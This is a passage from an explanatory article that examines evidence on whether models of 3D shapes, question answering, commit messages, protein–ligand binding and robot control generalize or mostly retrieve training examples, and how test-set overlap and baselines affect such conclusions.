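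None of the methods did very well. Half of the retrieval baseline's predictions had an IoU below 0.43, and three-quarters were below 0.66. Even at an IoU of 0.59, two car models can differ considerably.

### What similar scores can prove

To support their claim that the networks work by recognition, Tatarchenko and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class and each pair of methods. The test finds the score at which two methods differ most in the share of their results that fall below it. Between networks and recognition baselines, this difference was not significant at the 5% level in the vast majority of classes. They therefore call the two kinds of method "statistically indistinguishable".

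Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. With 20 scores from each method, the test detects a difference only if the shares differ by more than about 43 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for 500 scores from each. In a class with few test shapes, two quite different methods could easily appear equal. The paper's other main result, that retrieval beat the networks on average, is also in some tension with the claim that they are indistinguishable. To argue that the methods are equal, an investigator would have to decide beforehand how large a difference is negligible, then show that the real difference is smaller.

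Two methods can also have identical score distributions while succeeding on different objects. Suppose one method scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four chairs, and another scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the same chairs. The test would find no difference, although the first method does best on the chair where the second does worst. A more direct check would measure the IoU between the network's shape and the retrieved shape for each picture, and compare it with the same measurement for control learners.

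### Changing the task so that retrieval stops working

In the original set-up, all objects of a class face the same way in the stored data, whatever angle the picture shows. This rewards a network that recognizes a chair and outputs a standard one. Tatarchenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with every shape turned to match the camera's view. The clustering baseline no longer worked, so they dropped it. The retrieval baseline now had to treat each view of an object as a separate shape, and its IoU fell more than that of OGN or Matryoshka Networks, the third of the original networks.

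They also recommended the F-score, which compares surfaces instead of volumes. Precision P is the share of the predicted surface that lies close to the correct one, and recall R is the share of the correct surface that lies close to the predicted one. The F-score is 2PR/(P + R). When "close" meant within 1% of the width of the space around the object, retrieval was no longer a clear winner. On chairs, Matryoshka Networks scored 0.27, retrieval 0.20 and the oracle 0.23. On filing cabinets, the scores were 0.36, 0.14 and 0.25.

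Beating the oracle suggests that a network is producing shapes it hasn't stored, but doesn't prove it. The oracle chooses its shape by IoU, so another stored shape might have a better F-score. The retrieval baseline also stores each training object only at the five angles from which the researchers rendered it, so a network could beat retrieval by recalling a stored chair and rotating it to fit the picture, without inferring anything new about the chair's shape.

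Two of the original researchers later helped design a harder test. In *Fostering Generalization in Single-view 3D Reconstruction* (2021), Bechtold, Tatarchenko and colleagues trained networks on planes, cars and chairs, then tested them on 13 other classes and on scenes with two objects. The networks received exact depth maps, which record the distance to the object at each pixel, so the visible side should have been almost trivial to reconstruct. The table shows F-scores as percentages.

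| Network | Chairs (in training) | 13 new classes | Two objects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy Network | 40.8 | 29.3 | 18.3 |
| LDIF | 62.1 | 32.1 | 16.4 |
| HPN-SDF | 53.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

The network that did best on familiar chairs did worst on two-object scenes. An Occupancy Network trained on single chairs also failed to reconstruct two chairs side by side, even with an exact depth map of both. The new method, HPN-SDF, averages the outputs of separate networks run on small patches of the image and on the whole image. It scored 56.5 on lamps without having trained on any, compared with 18.8 for the Occupancy Network.

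A test on new classes rules out retrieval of whole objects, because a whole plane, car or chair doesn't make a good lamp, but it leaves retrieval of fragments possible. A small patch that shows a thin rod looks much the same on a chair leg as on a lamp stand, and Bechtold and colleagues designed their method to recombine such parts. Chatterjee's network of small lookup tables also generalized by combining small stored pieces.

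### Questions that repeat the training set

In open-domain question answering, a model answers factual questions without being given a passage that contains the answer. Lewis and colleagues examined three popular test sets: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which come from search-engine queries, and TriviaQA, which comes from trivia websites. None contained exact duplicates of training questions. But people often ask the same thing in slightly different words, and the datasets' creators had divided the questions at random, so some test questions were paraphrases of training questions. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" is in a test set, and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" is in the corresponding training set.

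Software can't reliably detect such rewordings, so Lewis and colleagues used human annotators. They took 1,000 random test questions from each dataset and, for each question, listed up to 50 training questions with a similar answer. Three experts then marked any that asked the same thing. Two people both checked 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time. The table shows how many test questions had a reworded copy in the training set, how many had an answer that occurred there, and what share BART and the nearest-neighbour baseline answered correctly.

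| Dataset | Repeated question | Repeated answer | BART | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% | 26.7% | 28.9% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% | 27.4% | 26.4% |

Most of the repeats were easy to spot. In a sample of 100, 81 differed from the training question by only one or two words, and only 5 needed a sophisticated understanding of language to match. The baseline beat BART on two datasets and lost on the third, but two of the margins were tiny. It led by about 7 questions out of 3,610 on Natural Questions and trailed by about 20 out of 2,032 on WebQuestions.

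### Splitting the score by overlap

Lewis and colleagues also divided the test questions into those with a reworded copy in training, new questions whose answer occurred in training, and questions whose answer never occurred in training. The next table gives the results for Natural Questions. BART and T5-11B are *closed-book* models, which answer from what they stored during training. Fusion-in-Decoder is an *open-book* model, which fetches and reads 100 Wikipedia documents before answering.

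| Model | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour baseline | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

An overall score is the sum of the group scores, each multiplied by the group's share of the questions. Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the set, so they contribute about 0.325 × 67.6, or 22 points, to BART's total. They contribute 23 points each to the baseline and Fusion-in-Decoder, and 25 to T5-11B, which scores highest on the repeats but not overall. Because these contributions are so similar, almost all the difference between the best and worst overall scores comes from the rest of the test.

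The baseline necessarily scores zero in the last column because it can only return answers from the training set. BART can generate any answer, yet it did barely better, with 0.8% on Natural Questions and TriviaQA and 1.6% on WebQuestions. This is much stronger evidence of retrieval than the near-tie in overall scores, because it shows that BART also fails when the answer is not in the training set.

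The totals also hide differences between the baseline and BART. On TriviaQA, the baseline answered 81.5% of the repeated questions correctly, against 67.3% for BART. On new questions with familiar answers, BART did better, with 16.3% against 11.2%. So BART was worse at recalling answers to repeated questions, but it had some ability to connect a new question with a known answer. To do that, it would have to recognize that the question is about a person or place it knows from training, even when no training question asks the same thing.

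A lower score on new questions may not come entirely from the loss of memorized answers, because the groups may also differ in difficulty. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are less likely to land in the group with new answers. Even Fusion-in-Decoder, which can look things up, scored only about half as well on that group as on the repeats. To separate the two causes, an investigator could train another model on the same data with the reworded copies of test questions removed. If that model's score also falls by 20 points between the two groups, memorization isn't needed to explain a 20-point fall in the suspect model.

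### BART on questions with little overlap

Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, tested BART on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia passages, but removed the passages so that BART had to answer from memory. Only about 1% of the test questions had a reworded copy in the training data. BART scored 1.5% on this version of SQuAD, compared with 30.0% on WebQuestions.

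On WebQuestions, 88.5% of BART's answers, right or wrong, occurred in the training set, although only 59.3% of the correct answers to the test questions did. Of the 609 answers BART got right, 604 occurred in the training set, and the other 5 combined words from training answers and from the question. BART had evidently learned to reply with training answers even when the correct answer was something else.

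That pattern fits retrieval, but it also fits a model that treats the training answers as a fixed list and picks the most plausible one. A model that retrieves should give the answer to the most similar training question, while a model that chooses from a list could give any answer of the right type. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to check whether each of BART's 1,189 wrong answers that came from the training set belonged to the nearest training question.

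BART may also have scored low on SQuAD because it had not stored the facts, and no rule can produce an unfamiliar date or surname from others. Wang and colleagues trained BART further on all the SQuAD passages, but its score rose only to 1.8%. When they hid the answers in those passages and had it fill the gaps, it recovered 2.7% of them. With only 20 passages it recovered 87.3%, so it could store the facts when there were few of them. When they cut the number of passages until BART retained most of the relevant facts, it still failed on most of the questions. The low score therefore reflects both facts that BART had not stored and difficulty in using those it had.

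### Commit messages

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Machine-Translation-Based Commit Message Generation*, studied a network that writes commit messages, the short descriptions programmers attach to each change they save to shared code. Most of the network's good messages described changes that closely resembled changes in the training set. About 16% of the messages in the dataset came from automatic tools or described trivial, repetitive changes, and the network's score dropped sharply once the researchers removed them. They then built NNGen, which finds the most similar stored change and reuses its message. NNGen scored 21% higher than the network on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and ran more than 2,600 times faster. Conventional wording raises BLEU scores, and a reused human message already has it. The result is a good reason to prefer NNGen, but it doesn't show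 that the network was also reusing stored messages.

### Drug binding and familiar proteins

Researchers can group test questions by whether the training set contains a reworded copy, but proteins resemble one another by degrees, so their groups are harder to define. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Researchers call the attached molecule a *ligand*, the strength of the attachment its *affinity*, and the ligand's position and shape in the protein its *pose*. *Co-folding models* predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together, and some also predict the affinity.

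The preprint *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) measured how the accuracy of such models depends on the number of related proteins in public data. All three authors list a company, DeepBio Scientific, among their affiliations. They grouped the proteins in PDBbind, a public collection of measured affinities and structures, into families by sequence similarity. A protein's *family support* is the number of PDBbind structures in its family, including its own.

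They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured affinity at each level of support. They used only complexes (proteins with a bound ligand) whose affinities fell within a fixed range, because large families tend to contain a wider range of affinities, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

| Method | 1 | 2–5 | 6–20 | 21–80 | 81–300 | 301 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
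| Nesso-1, a co-folding model | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Nearest ligands | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Random forest | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Nesso-1's correlation rose by 0.446 from the smallest families to the largest. On the same 2,147 complexes, the correlation of the nearest-ligand baseline, which predicts affinity from the most similar ligands, fell by 0.035. The random forest, a standard statistical model given a summary of the ligand and of the protein's composition, did not improve with family size either. In families with five or fewer structures, the random forest's correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1.

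The researchers did not let the flat baseline use any example from the protein's own family, so it could not benefit from a large family. It shows that large families aren't simply easier for every method, but it doesn't show how a retrieval program would perform with the whole training set.

Their *family-mean* predictor, which ignores the ligand and returns the average affinity of the protein's family, comes closer to that. With a random split into training and test data, it reached a correlation of 0.564, nearly the same as Nesso-1's overall 0.588. A random forest given only the protein scored about 0.64 on a random split and between 0.25 and 0.33 when its training data left out the test families. A program can therefore score well on a benchmark with a random split without using any information about the ligand.

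Nesso-1 does more than return a family average, although the two score similarly. The average is the same for every ligand of a family, so it can't rank them. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues separated differences between families from differences within them. Within families of more than 300 structures, Nesso-1's correlation was 0.54, but within families of 2 to 5 it was −0.05, so it couldn't rank ligands there either. The 0.54 correlation could come from recalling similar pairs of protein and ligand or from learning a rule that holds only within a well-studied family, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

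Restricting the analysis to proteins whose exact sequence occurred nowhere else in the collection didn't shrink the gap, so repeats of the same protein aren't the cause. Nesso-1 also did no better on ligands that resembled others in the collection, and in small families it did slightly worse on them. A baseline that searched only for similar ligands would therefore have missed the kind of similarity that matters here.

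### Missing information or missing skill

A model might have low accuracy on a rare protein because it can't generalize beyond the proteins it was trained on, or because its input lacked something it needed. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested the second possibility on Boltz-2, another co-folding model, using poses instead of affinities. They ran it on 50 proteins without relatives in PDBbind and 50 from large families, with and without a *multiple sequence alignment*. This alignment lines up the sequences of related proteins from many organisms and can show which parts of a protein touch.

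| Proteins | Correct poses without the alignment | Correct poses with the alignment |
|---|---|---|
| No relatives in PDBbind | 2% | 46% |
| Large families | 66% | 66% |

Adding the alignment corrected the predictions for 22 of the 50 rare proteins and made none worse. A model that could only return stored poses would have gained much less from extra information about an unfamiliar protein. On the large families, Boltz-2 did just as well without the alignment, perhaps because it had already stored equivalent information about them during training. The experiment doesn't explain Nesso-1's affinity results, because it used a different model and task.

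The remaining difference of 20 points may have little to do with training. Smina, an older program that fits ligands into proteins with a fixed scoring formula, found the correct pose for 62% of the rare proteins and 86% of those from large families. It learns nothing from the families in the test, so its lower score on the rare proteins suggests that they were harder. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues don't subtract smina's gap from Boltz-2's, because smina received the protein's real structure and Boltz-2 had to predict it.

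They accept that the same problem limits their main result. Family support is a proxy for what a model saw in training, and Nesso-1's developers haven't disclosed its training data cut-off date. Well-studied proteins may also be easier to work with in the laboratory, which could make their measurements more reliable. The flat baselines are evidence against a general effect of this kind, but they are weak predictors and might not benefit from cleaner data as much as a strong one would.

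Researchers who can retrain a model can remove the overlap instead of measuring its effect. Graber and colleagues (2025) did this in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, which introduced a cleaned version of the data called PDBbind CleanSplit. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues cite it as one of two studies in which removing the overlap lowered apparent accuracy. They also cite Volkov and colleagues (2022), who found that nearest-neighbour baselines were already strong on this task and that models given only the ligand or only the protein could match models given both. Unlike retraining, MIRAGE works on finished models whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect or change.

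### Whether predicted poses move towards training poses

Splitting results by overlap with the training data shows where a model succeeds, but not whether its wrong answers resemble training examples. Runs N' Poses, a benchmark by Škrinjar and colleagues (2026), contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures that became public after the co-folding models' training data ended. It rates each structure by how closely the ligand's real pose and surroundings match anything in that data. The models do much better on structures that match closely.

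The rating is still far from reliable for individual cases. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic et al., 2026) analysed sets of 25 predictions from seven co-folding models on this benchmark. Every prediction from every model was correct for one structure with a similarity of 4.6%, while four of six models got every prediction wrong for another with a similarity of 90.2%.

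Broster and colleagues compared the similarity rating with a measure of how closely a model's 25 predictions agree with one another. The models' top predictions were correct 82% of the time when the predictions agreed strongly but similarity to the training data was low, compared with 31% when similarity was high but the predictions disagreed. A model that repeatedly predicts the same correct pose without a similar training example is unlikely to be copying one, at least by this definition of similarity. They note that the models may still rely on patterns in the training data that the rating doesn't capture.

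These ratings describe the correct pose. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, applied a version of the same measure to the poses that Boltz-2 actually generates. For a generated pose and a training ligand k, it combines three quantities:

- Fₖ, the overlap between their chemical features, such as charged groups and rings,
- Pₖ, the share of the generated ligand's volume that lies outside the training ligand, and
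- cₖ, the share of the surrounding protein that also surrounds the training ligand.

The score is the highest value, over all training ligands, of

cₖ(½Fₖ + ½(1 − Pₖ))

For example, if a pose shares 80% of its features with a training ligand, 20% of its volume lies outside that ligand, and 90% of its surroundings match, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A ligand at a completely different site scores zero, no matter how similar its shape is, because none of its surroundings match.

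Hasyim tested three structures from Runs N' Poses (8A3A, 8CJG and 8C3U), with different results. For 8A3A, Boltz-2 produced the correct pose, which scored 0.85. That pose was close to a training pose, so a model that copied and a model that had learned the physics would have given the same answer. For 8CJG, the correct pose had a very low score, and Boltz-2 still generated it 74% of the time. For 8C3U, Boltz-2 never generated the correct pose. Its three favoured poses were all at least 20 ångströms from the right place, compared with a 2-ångström limit for a roughly correct pose, and they scored several times higher than the correct pose.

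The last two structures are the informative ones because their correct answers differ from the nearest answers in the training data. Boltz-2 gave the correct answer for one and an answer closer to the training data for the other. Hasyim chose the structures to cover both high and low similarity to the training data, so three of them can't show how often each outcome occurs.

Even the result for 8C3U needs a reference value before it counts as evidence of copying. Few training ligands occupy the site of the correct pose, so almost any mistake that put the ligand in a more commonly occupied pocket would have raised the score. An investigator could run a docking program such as smina on the same protein and score its wrong poses in the same way. If smina's poses are just as close to the training ligands as Boltz-2's, Boltz-2 may only have chosen the wrong pocket. Retrieval becomes the better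 explanation if Boltz-2's poses are much closer, down to the angle of the ligand and the position of its chemical groups.

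## How closely robot policies follow their training demonstrations

A robot *policy* is a program that turns what the robot senses into movements. In *imitation learning*, developers train the policy on demonstrations, recordings of a person or a planning program doing the task. Many policies predict movements in *action chunks*, short sequences that the robot carries out, in full or in part, before the policy uses new sensor readings. A *diffusion policy* takes the robot's camera images as input and generates each chunk by removing noise in steps, the way diffusion models generate pictures. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) combines a large network already trained on pictures and text (the *backbone*) with a part that produces actions, so it can follow instructions in words.

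An investigator can run a robot policy and a lookup that replays stored chunks on the same task, then compare how often each succeeds. Each chunk the policy outputs is a list of numbers, so the investigator can also measure its distance to the stored chunks.

### Thirty demonstrations of grasping a cup

He and colleagues used 30 demonstrations to train a diffusion policy to grasp a cup. The cup was placed at evenly spaced positions around an empty square in the middle of the workspace. Each position had one demonstration, so the training data never included two ways of reaching a cup in the same place. One camera had a fixed view of the scene and another was on the robot's wrist.

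They then put the cup between training positions, moved it slowly across the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added distractions, such as a roll of tape, a hammer or different lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's picture with a photograph of a cat or a dog. In every case, the policy reproduced one of the training movements almost exactly. If it had learned how the cup's position determines the movement, it should have produced intermediate movements when the cup was between training positions.

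Their similarity score, introduced in the first section, is

S = 1 − d₁/D

where d₁ is the average distance from the robot's path to the closest training path, and D is the distance between that training path and the second-closest one. A replay scores 1 and a path halfway between the two scores 0.5, but S can go lower when more than two demonstrations are relevant. If the cup stands in the centre of four training positions that form a square, and paths shift in proportion to the cup, a properly interpolated path lies 0.71 times the spacing from each training path, which gives an S of 0.29. For cups placed between training positions, the diffusion policy closely followed one of the nearest training paths, which is clear evidence against interpolation.

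The tests with distractions are weaker evidence. The cup stayed at a training position, so the correct movement was a training movement, and a policy that had learned to ignore hammers would also have scored close to 1. Even the photographs of the cat and the dog replaced only the fixed camera's view. The informative tests are the two out of seven in which the policy chose the wrong training movement, because a lookup fails by returning a complete demonstration for the wrong cup position. He et al. also found that unfamiliar pictures tended to produce the same one or two movements.

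In a workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues added two simulated tasks with 196 training demonstrations each. For moving a can between tables, the average S was 0.88 and the paths deviated from the closest demonstration by 2.0 mm on average. For placing a square ring on a peg, the averages were 0.82 and 4.4 mm. These scores are hard to judge without the same figures for new demonstrations, because with 196 recordings of one task, a new recording by the same person might also lie very close to a stored one.

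The strongest support comes from other kinds of policies. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), the later conference version, compared three policies trained on the same data. Action Chunking with Transformers, which doesn't use diffusion, interpolated between demonstrations but handled unfamiliar images poorly. GR00T, an extensively pretrained VLA, interpolated and handled them well, although in their conference slides He and colleagues describe its behaviour on unfamiliar input as a mix of interpolation and memorization. Because these two controls interpolated, the copying can't be an inevitable result of having so few demonstrations.

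The way developers train diffusion policies probably contributes to how closely they follow their demonstrations. As with image generators, a diffusion policy that fit its training data perfectly would reproduce the training examples. He et al. held out a third of their data and found that the error on the held-out data was lowest after about 650 training steps, when the policy still couldn't accurately reproduce even the movements it was trained on. Developers therefore train for much longer, which brings the policy closer to copying its training examples.

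### A lookup table in place of the policy

To test whether explicit retrieval would work just as well, He and colleagues built the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A small network turns the two camera images, and optionally the position of the robot's hand, into an embedding. It learns to give two altered versions of the same moment similar embeddings and different moments dissimilar ones. When the robot runs, ALT finds the stored moment whose embedding is most similar to the current one and returns the movement that followed it. If that similarity is below a set threshold, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar and the robot switches to a safe fallback.

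When the cup was at positions used in training, ALT and the diffusion policy both succeeded in 100% of trials on the real robot. ALT needed about 0.009 seconds per decision and 45.5 MB of storage, compared with 2.65 seconds and 5.3 GB for the diffusion policy. A lookup that compared raw pixels also found the right demonstration every time, but the robot succeeded in only 63.3% of trials.

The tie between ALT and the diffusion policy is weak evidence of how the diffusion policy works. At a training position, the correct movement is already stored, so a lookup and a policy that had learned to interpolate should both succeed. Comparing scores with the cup between training positions would be more useful, because a replayed movement may miss it there.

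He and colleagues limit their claims to small datasets and say that ALT needed careful tuning. They expect ALT will probably not scale well to large datasets, because its store grows with every demonstration while the diffusion policy stays the same size.

### Nine models and a lookup on the same tasks

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) made a much larger comparison in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*. They used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects according to written instructions. Their test covered 40 tasks with 1,693 demonstrations, and each policy made 2,000 attempts, 50 per task. They also used 420 variants from LIBERO-Plus, which changes the same tasks in seven ways, such as moving the camera or rewording the instruction. There were 60 variants for each kind of change.

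Grachev and colleagues credit VINN, a nearest-neighbour method from 2022, with showing that averaging the actions of the closest stored examples, as measured by learned visual features, can compete with a trained policy. Their lookup stores every second frame of the demonstrations, about 137,000 frames, each with the action chunk that followed it. It measures distance by combining image features, the robot's state, the instruction, the time since the start and the recent past. It finds the 13 closest frames, each from a different demonstration, and averages their action chunks, giving closer ones more weight. A simpler version compares only images, uses eight neighbours and searches only demonstrations of the correct task.

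| Policy | Success on LIBERO | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, the best VLA | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| MolmoAct2, a VLA | 97.5% | 82.6% |
| Lookup, 13 neighbours | 91.7% | 82.4% |
| Lookup, images only | 88.7% | 75.5% |
| VLA-JEPA, a VLA | 97.2% | 74.0% |
| X-VLA, a VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% |
| π0-FAST, a VLA | 90.6% | 25.7% |

The 13-neighbour lookup beat seven of the nine VLAs on LIBERO-Plus, and its score fell the least when the tasks changed. A high LIBERO score is therefore not good evidence that a policy can do more than reuse its demonstrations. Some of the VLAs may have been weaker than they should be, though, since the public versions of π0 and SmolVLA did worse than their developers had reported.

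This lookup blends 13 chunks, which can produce a movement that nobody demonstrated, so it is not retrieval in the strict sense. Success on LIBERO fell to 78.6% with only the single nearest moment, and was 85.2% with two neighbours and 89.4% with four. The difference is clearer in the failure rates, which were 2.3% for π0.5, 8.3% for the 13-neighbour lookup and 21.4% for the single-neighbour version. Even the single-neighbour version searches again at every step, so it can switch between demonstrations in the middle of a task and follow a path that no single demonstration contains.

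The distance measure mattered even more than the number of neighbours. Comparing raw pixels cut the lookup's success rate to 57.2%, while comparing features from DINOv2, another image network, gave 83.4%. Someone who tried only raw pixels would have concluded that retrieval explains little of the VLAs' success. Grachev and colleagues tuned their lookup on a fifth of the official test starts, which could have inflated its score, but the lookup did equally well on the other starts (91.6%).

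### Where the lookup falls behind

The overall LIBERO-Plus scores combine results from changes that leave the correct movement almost the same and changes that can require a different movement. Separating the two kinds gives a better comparison of the lookup with the best VLA.

| What changed | π0.5 | Lookup, 13 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 68% | 73% |
| Instruction | 92% | 98% |
| Lighting | 100% | 92% |
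| Background | 93% | 97% |
| Image noise | 83% | 92% |
| Robot's starting state | 78% | 58% |
| Layout of the objects | 83% | 67% |

The first five changes affect what the policy sees or reads, and the lookup did slightly better on them on average (90% against 87%). The last two can make a stored movement miss its target, and π0.5 led on them by 20 and 16 points. We would expect this pattern if π0.5 can adapt its movements and the lookup mostly can't. The evidence is limited, because the two leads are only about 12 and 10 of the 60 variants. Grachev and colleagues also note that LIBERO-Plus mostly preserves the original solutions, so even these two changes don't test whether a policy can produce entirely new movements.

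Another of their experiments is evidence against retrieval in two of the other models. They ran the image-only lookup again, but measured distance with features from each VLA's own backbone. Comparing the lookup's outputs with the model's would be nearly circular, as it was for image classifiers, but they compared success rates instead. With features from π0-FAST, the lookup succeeded on 74.0% of the LIBERO-Plus variants, while π0-FAST itself succeeded on 25.7%. With features from π0, the lookup succeeded on only 17.9% of the ordinary LIBERO attempts, while π0 itself succeeded on 71.9%. If either model worked by finding the closest stored moment in these features, its success rate should have been close to the lookup's.

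π0's features fail as a search key because fine-tuning on LIBERO grouped all the moments of a task into one cluster. The nearest neighbour therefore tends to come from the right task but the wrong stage. The experiment used only image features from one layer, so the model could still retrieve by another measure of similarity.

### Actions that are too close to the average demonstration

For an output comparison, Grachev and colleagues recorded the chunks that the VLAs produced during their own attempts. At each moment, they compared the VLA's chunk with the prediction of the image-only lookup. They measured the match with R², which is 1 if the prediction is perfect and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average. As a reference, they used demonstrations that they had left out of the lookup's store. The lookup's predictions matched these held-out actions with an R² of 0.78. For the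 VLAs, R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, and five of the eight models in this comparison were closer to the lookup than the held-out actions were. (The ninth, X-VLA, describes its movements in a different form.)

A learner that predicts average movements should also be closer, so those five may not be evidence of retrieval. As with the exam marks earlier, its predictions lack the random variation of a fresh demonstration. The lookup also averages out much of this variation because it combines eight neighbours.

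The size of the effect can be estimated. Let V be the variance of the ideal actions, s² the variance that demonstrators add at random, and b² the average squared difference between the ideal action now and the average ideal action at the k neighbours. With equal weights on the neighbours, the expected values are

R² for held-out actions = 1 − (b² + s² + s²/k)/(V + s²)

R² for a perfect learner = 1 − (b² + s²/k)/V

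The first is 0.78 and k is 8, so the second depends on how much of the remaining 0.22 comes from the demonstrators' random variation and how much from neighbours that match imperfectly.

| Share of the mismatch due to random variation | R² expected for a perfect learner |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Half | 0.86 |
| All | 0.97 |

So if the demonstrators varied enough, a model that copied nothing could match the lookup more closely than any of the eight VLAs did. We don't know how much they varied, or whether these VLAs predict averages. Several kinds of VLA generate varied samples instead. Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Much Ado About Noising* that a simple policy trained to predict actions directly, in two steps, performs about as well as policies that generate samples. A policy can therefore succeed on such tasks while predicting something close to an average.

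Grachev and colleagues also report that every model's chunks were closer to their nearest training chunk from the same task than the held-out chunks were. The models' median squared error was between 0.62 and 0.99 times the held-out figure. The same explanation could account for this result. They conclude only that the models' actions "remain close to the demonstrated actions", which is true however the models produce those actions.

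The reference has two other weaknesses. First, the VLAs' chunks respond to situations that the VLAs' own actions led to, while the held-out chunks respond to scenes in recorded demonstrations. A VLA that drifts into an unusual position has more distant neighbours and will match the lookup less well, however it generates its actions. Second, the VLAs had trained on the held-out demonstrations, which were excluded only from the lookup. If a VLA replayed one of these demonstrations, a search of the remaining ones would not find the original.

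Retraining a VLA on half the data would settle most of this. An investigator could randomly split each task's demonstrations into halves A and B, train the model only on A, and compare its actions with those of two lookups, one that searches A and one that searches B. Both halves contain the same amount of random variation, so a model that averages it out should be almost equally close to the two lookups, while a model that retrieves should be clearly closer to the lookup that searches A. The halves would still be dense enough for the comparison, since the 13-neighbour lookup succeeded 88.5% of the time with half the demonstrations.

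Even a policy that generalises instead of retrieving demonstrations would be slightly closer to half A than to the other half, because it learned its averages from A. A policy trained on A with too little capacity to store individual demonstrations would show how large this difference normally is. The comparison should use the single nearest neighbour as well as the nearest eight, because averaging eight demonstrations hides the irregularities that would identify a particular one.

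### Counting returned actions

In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) programmed a demonstrator so that its rules would be known. It takes an observation of 16 numbers and produces an action of 16 numbers. An action is valid whenever its first number falls into one of four ranges, which shift with one number in the observation. The action's other 15 numbers are random, so a policy can match all 16 numbers of a training action only by copying it.

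The researchers define *retrieval* as the share of a policy's actions that fall within a distance limit of the nearest training action. They use limits of 5% and 25% of the average distance between two fresh actions by the demonstrator for the same observation. That average is about 1.7, so the limits are about 0.08 and 0.42. The reference value also comes from fresh actions by the demonstrator.

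This measure distinguishes retrieval from averaging out random variation. A learner that averages would output zero, the mean, for each of the 15 random numbers. Even the closest of 1,000 training actions would then usually be more than 0.5 away, outside both limits.

With 1,000 training actions, the diffusion policies often returned stored actions for the observations in their training data, even under the stricter limit. Almost none of the demonstrator's new actions fell within either limit. This was true whether the training data had one action for each of 1,000 observations, 10 for each of 100, or 100 for each of 10. A policy trained on one action per observation kept repeating that action, although the demonstrator would have varied between all four ranges. A policy trained on 100 actions per observation used all four ranges by returning different stored actions, so variety in a robot's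 behaviour is not evidence against retrieval.

For new observations, retrieval fell as the distance to the nearest training observation grew, and it fell fastest for the policy with one action per observation. But this policy also generalized poorly. In 58% of the tests with new observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 actions were valid, compared with 7% of the tests with training observations. A low retrieval rate on new input can therefore result from bad actions rather than good generalization.

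With 100,000 training actions, however, the same network's retrieval rate was close to zero, even for training observations. Trained on one action per observation, it matched the demonstrator's whole range of behaviour about as well as the policies trained on several. Chew Chia and colleagues inferred that it had combined information from many observations, because a policy that only returned its one stored action per observation could not have come so close to the demonstrator. This supports the restriction He and colleagues placed on their own claim. A diffusion policy may act as a lookup table when trained on little data but not when trained on more.

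It's unclear which side of that change the VLAs are on. The LIBERO demonstrations contain roughly 270,000 moments, but neighbouring moments in a demonstration are nearly identical, so this number can't be compared directly with 100,000 independent examples. The VLAs also trained on other data first. Chew Chia and colleagues leave open whether large robot models still copy.

Their second experiment shows how to measure demonstrators' variation on a more realistic task, in which a simulated robot unloads boxes from a truck. The demonstrator is a planning program that can choose among different boxes and grasps, and the researchers asked it for 200 separate plans in each of 507 situations. A person could also repeat a movement in simulation from exactly the same starting point. A few hundred such repeats on LIBERO would give a measured value for the unknown s² in the calculation above. The investigator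 would have to separate different ways of doing a task before averaging, because the average of a grasp from the left and a grasp from the right may miss the box.

### Repeating the old movement after the task has changed

A change that makes the old movement wrong is a harder test for a policy than a new camera view. LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 benchmark, changes the objects or instructions of LIBERO tasks. According to Grachev and colleagues, it showed that some policies keep executing memorized action patterns after such changes. High agreement with the nearest training examples can't reveal this error alone, because the policy repeats the old task's movement when the new task needs a different one.

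A policy can often succeed on the original benchmark without using the instruction. When Grachev and colleagues made their lookup ignore the instruction, success fell from 97.6% to 8.8% on the group of ten tasks that share a single scene. On the other three groups, the lookup still succeeded in 83% of attempts on average, and in 99.6% on one of them, because the picture was usually enough to identify the task. A policy trained on these demonstrations could learn which object to pick up in each scene without learning to use the instruction.

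A policy that has learned a rule for the scene would repeat the old movement after a change of instruction without retrieving any particular demonstration. To distinguish this from retrieval, an investigator could change the instruction and slightly move the object used in the demonstration. A policy following the rule would reach for that object at its new position, while one retrieving a stored movement would tend to reach for the object's original position.

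## Copies found in the output of image generators

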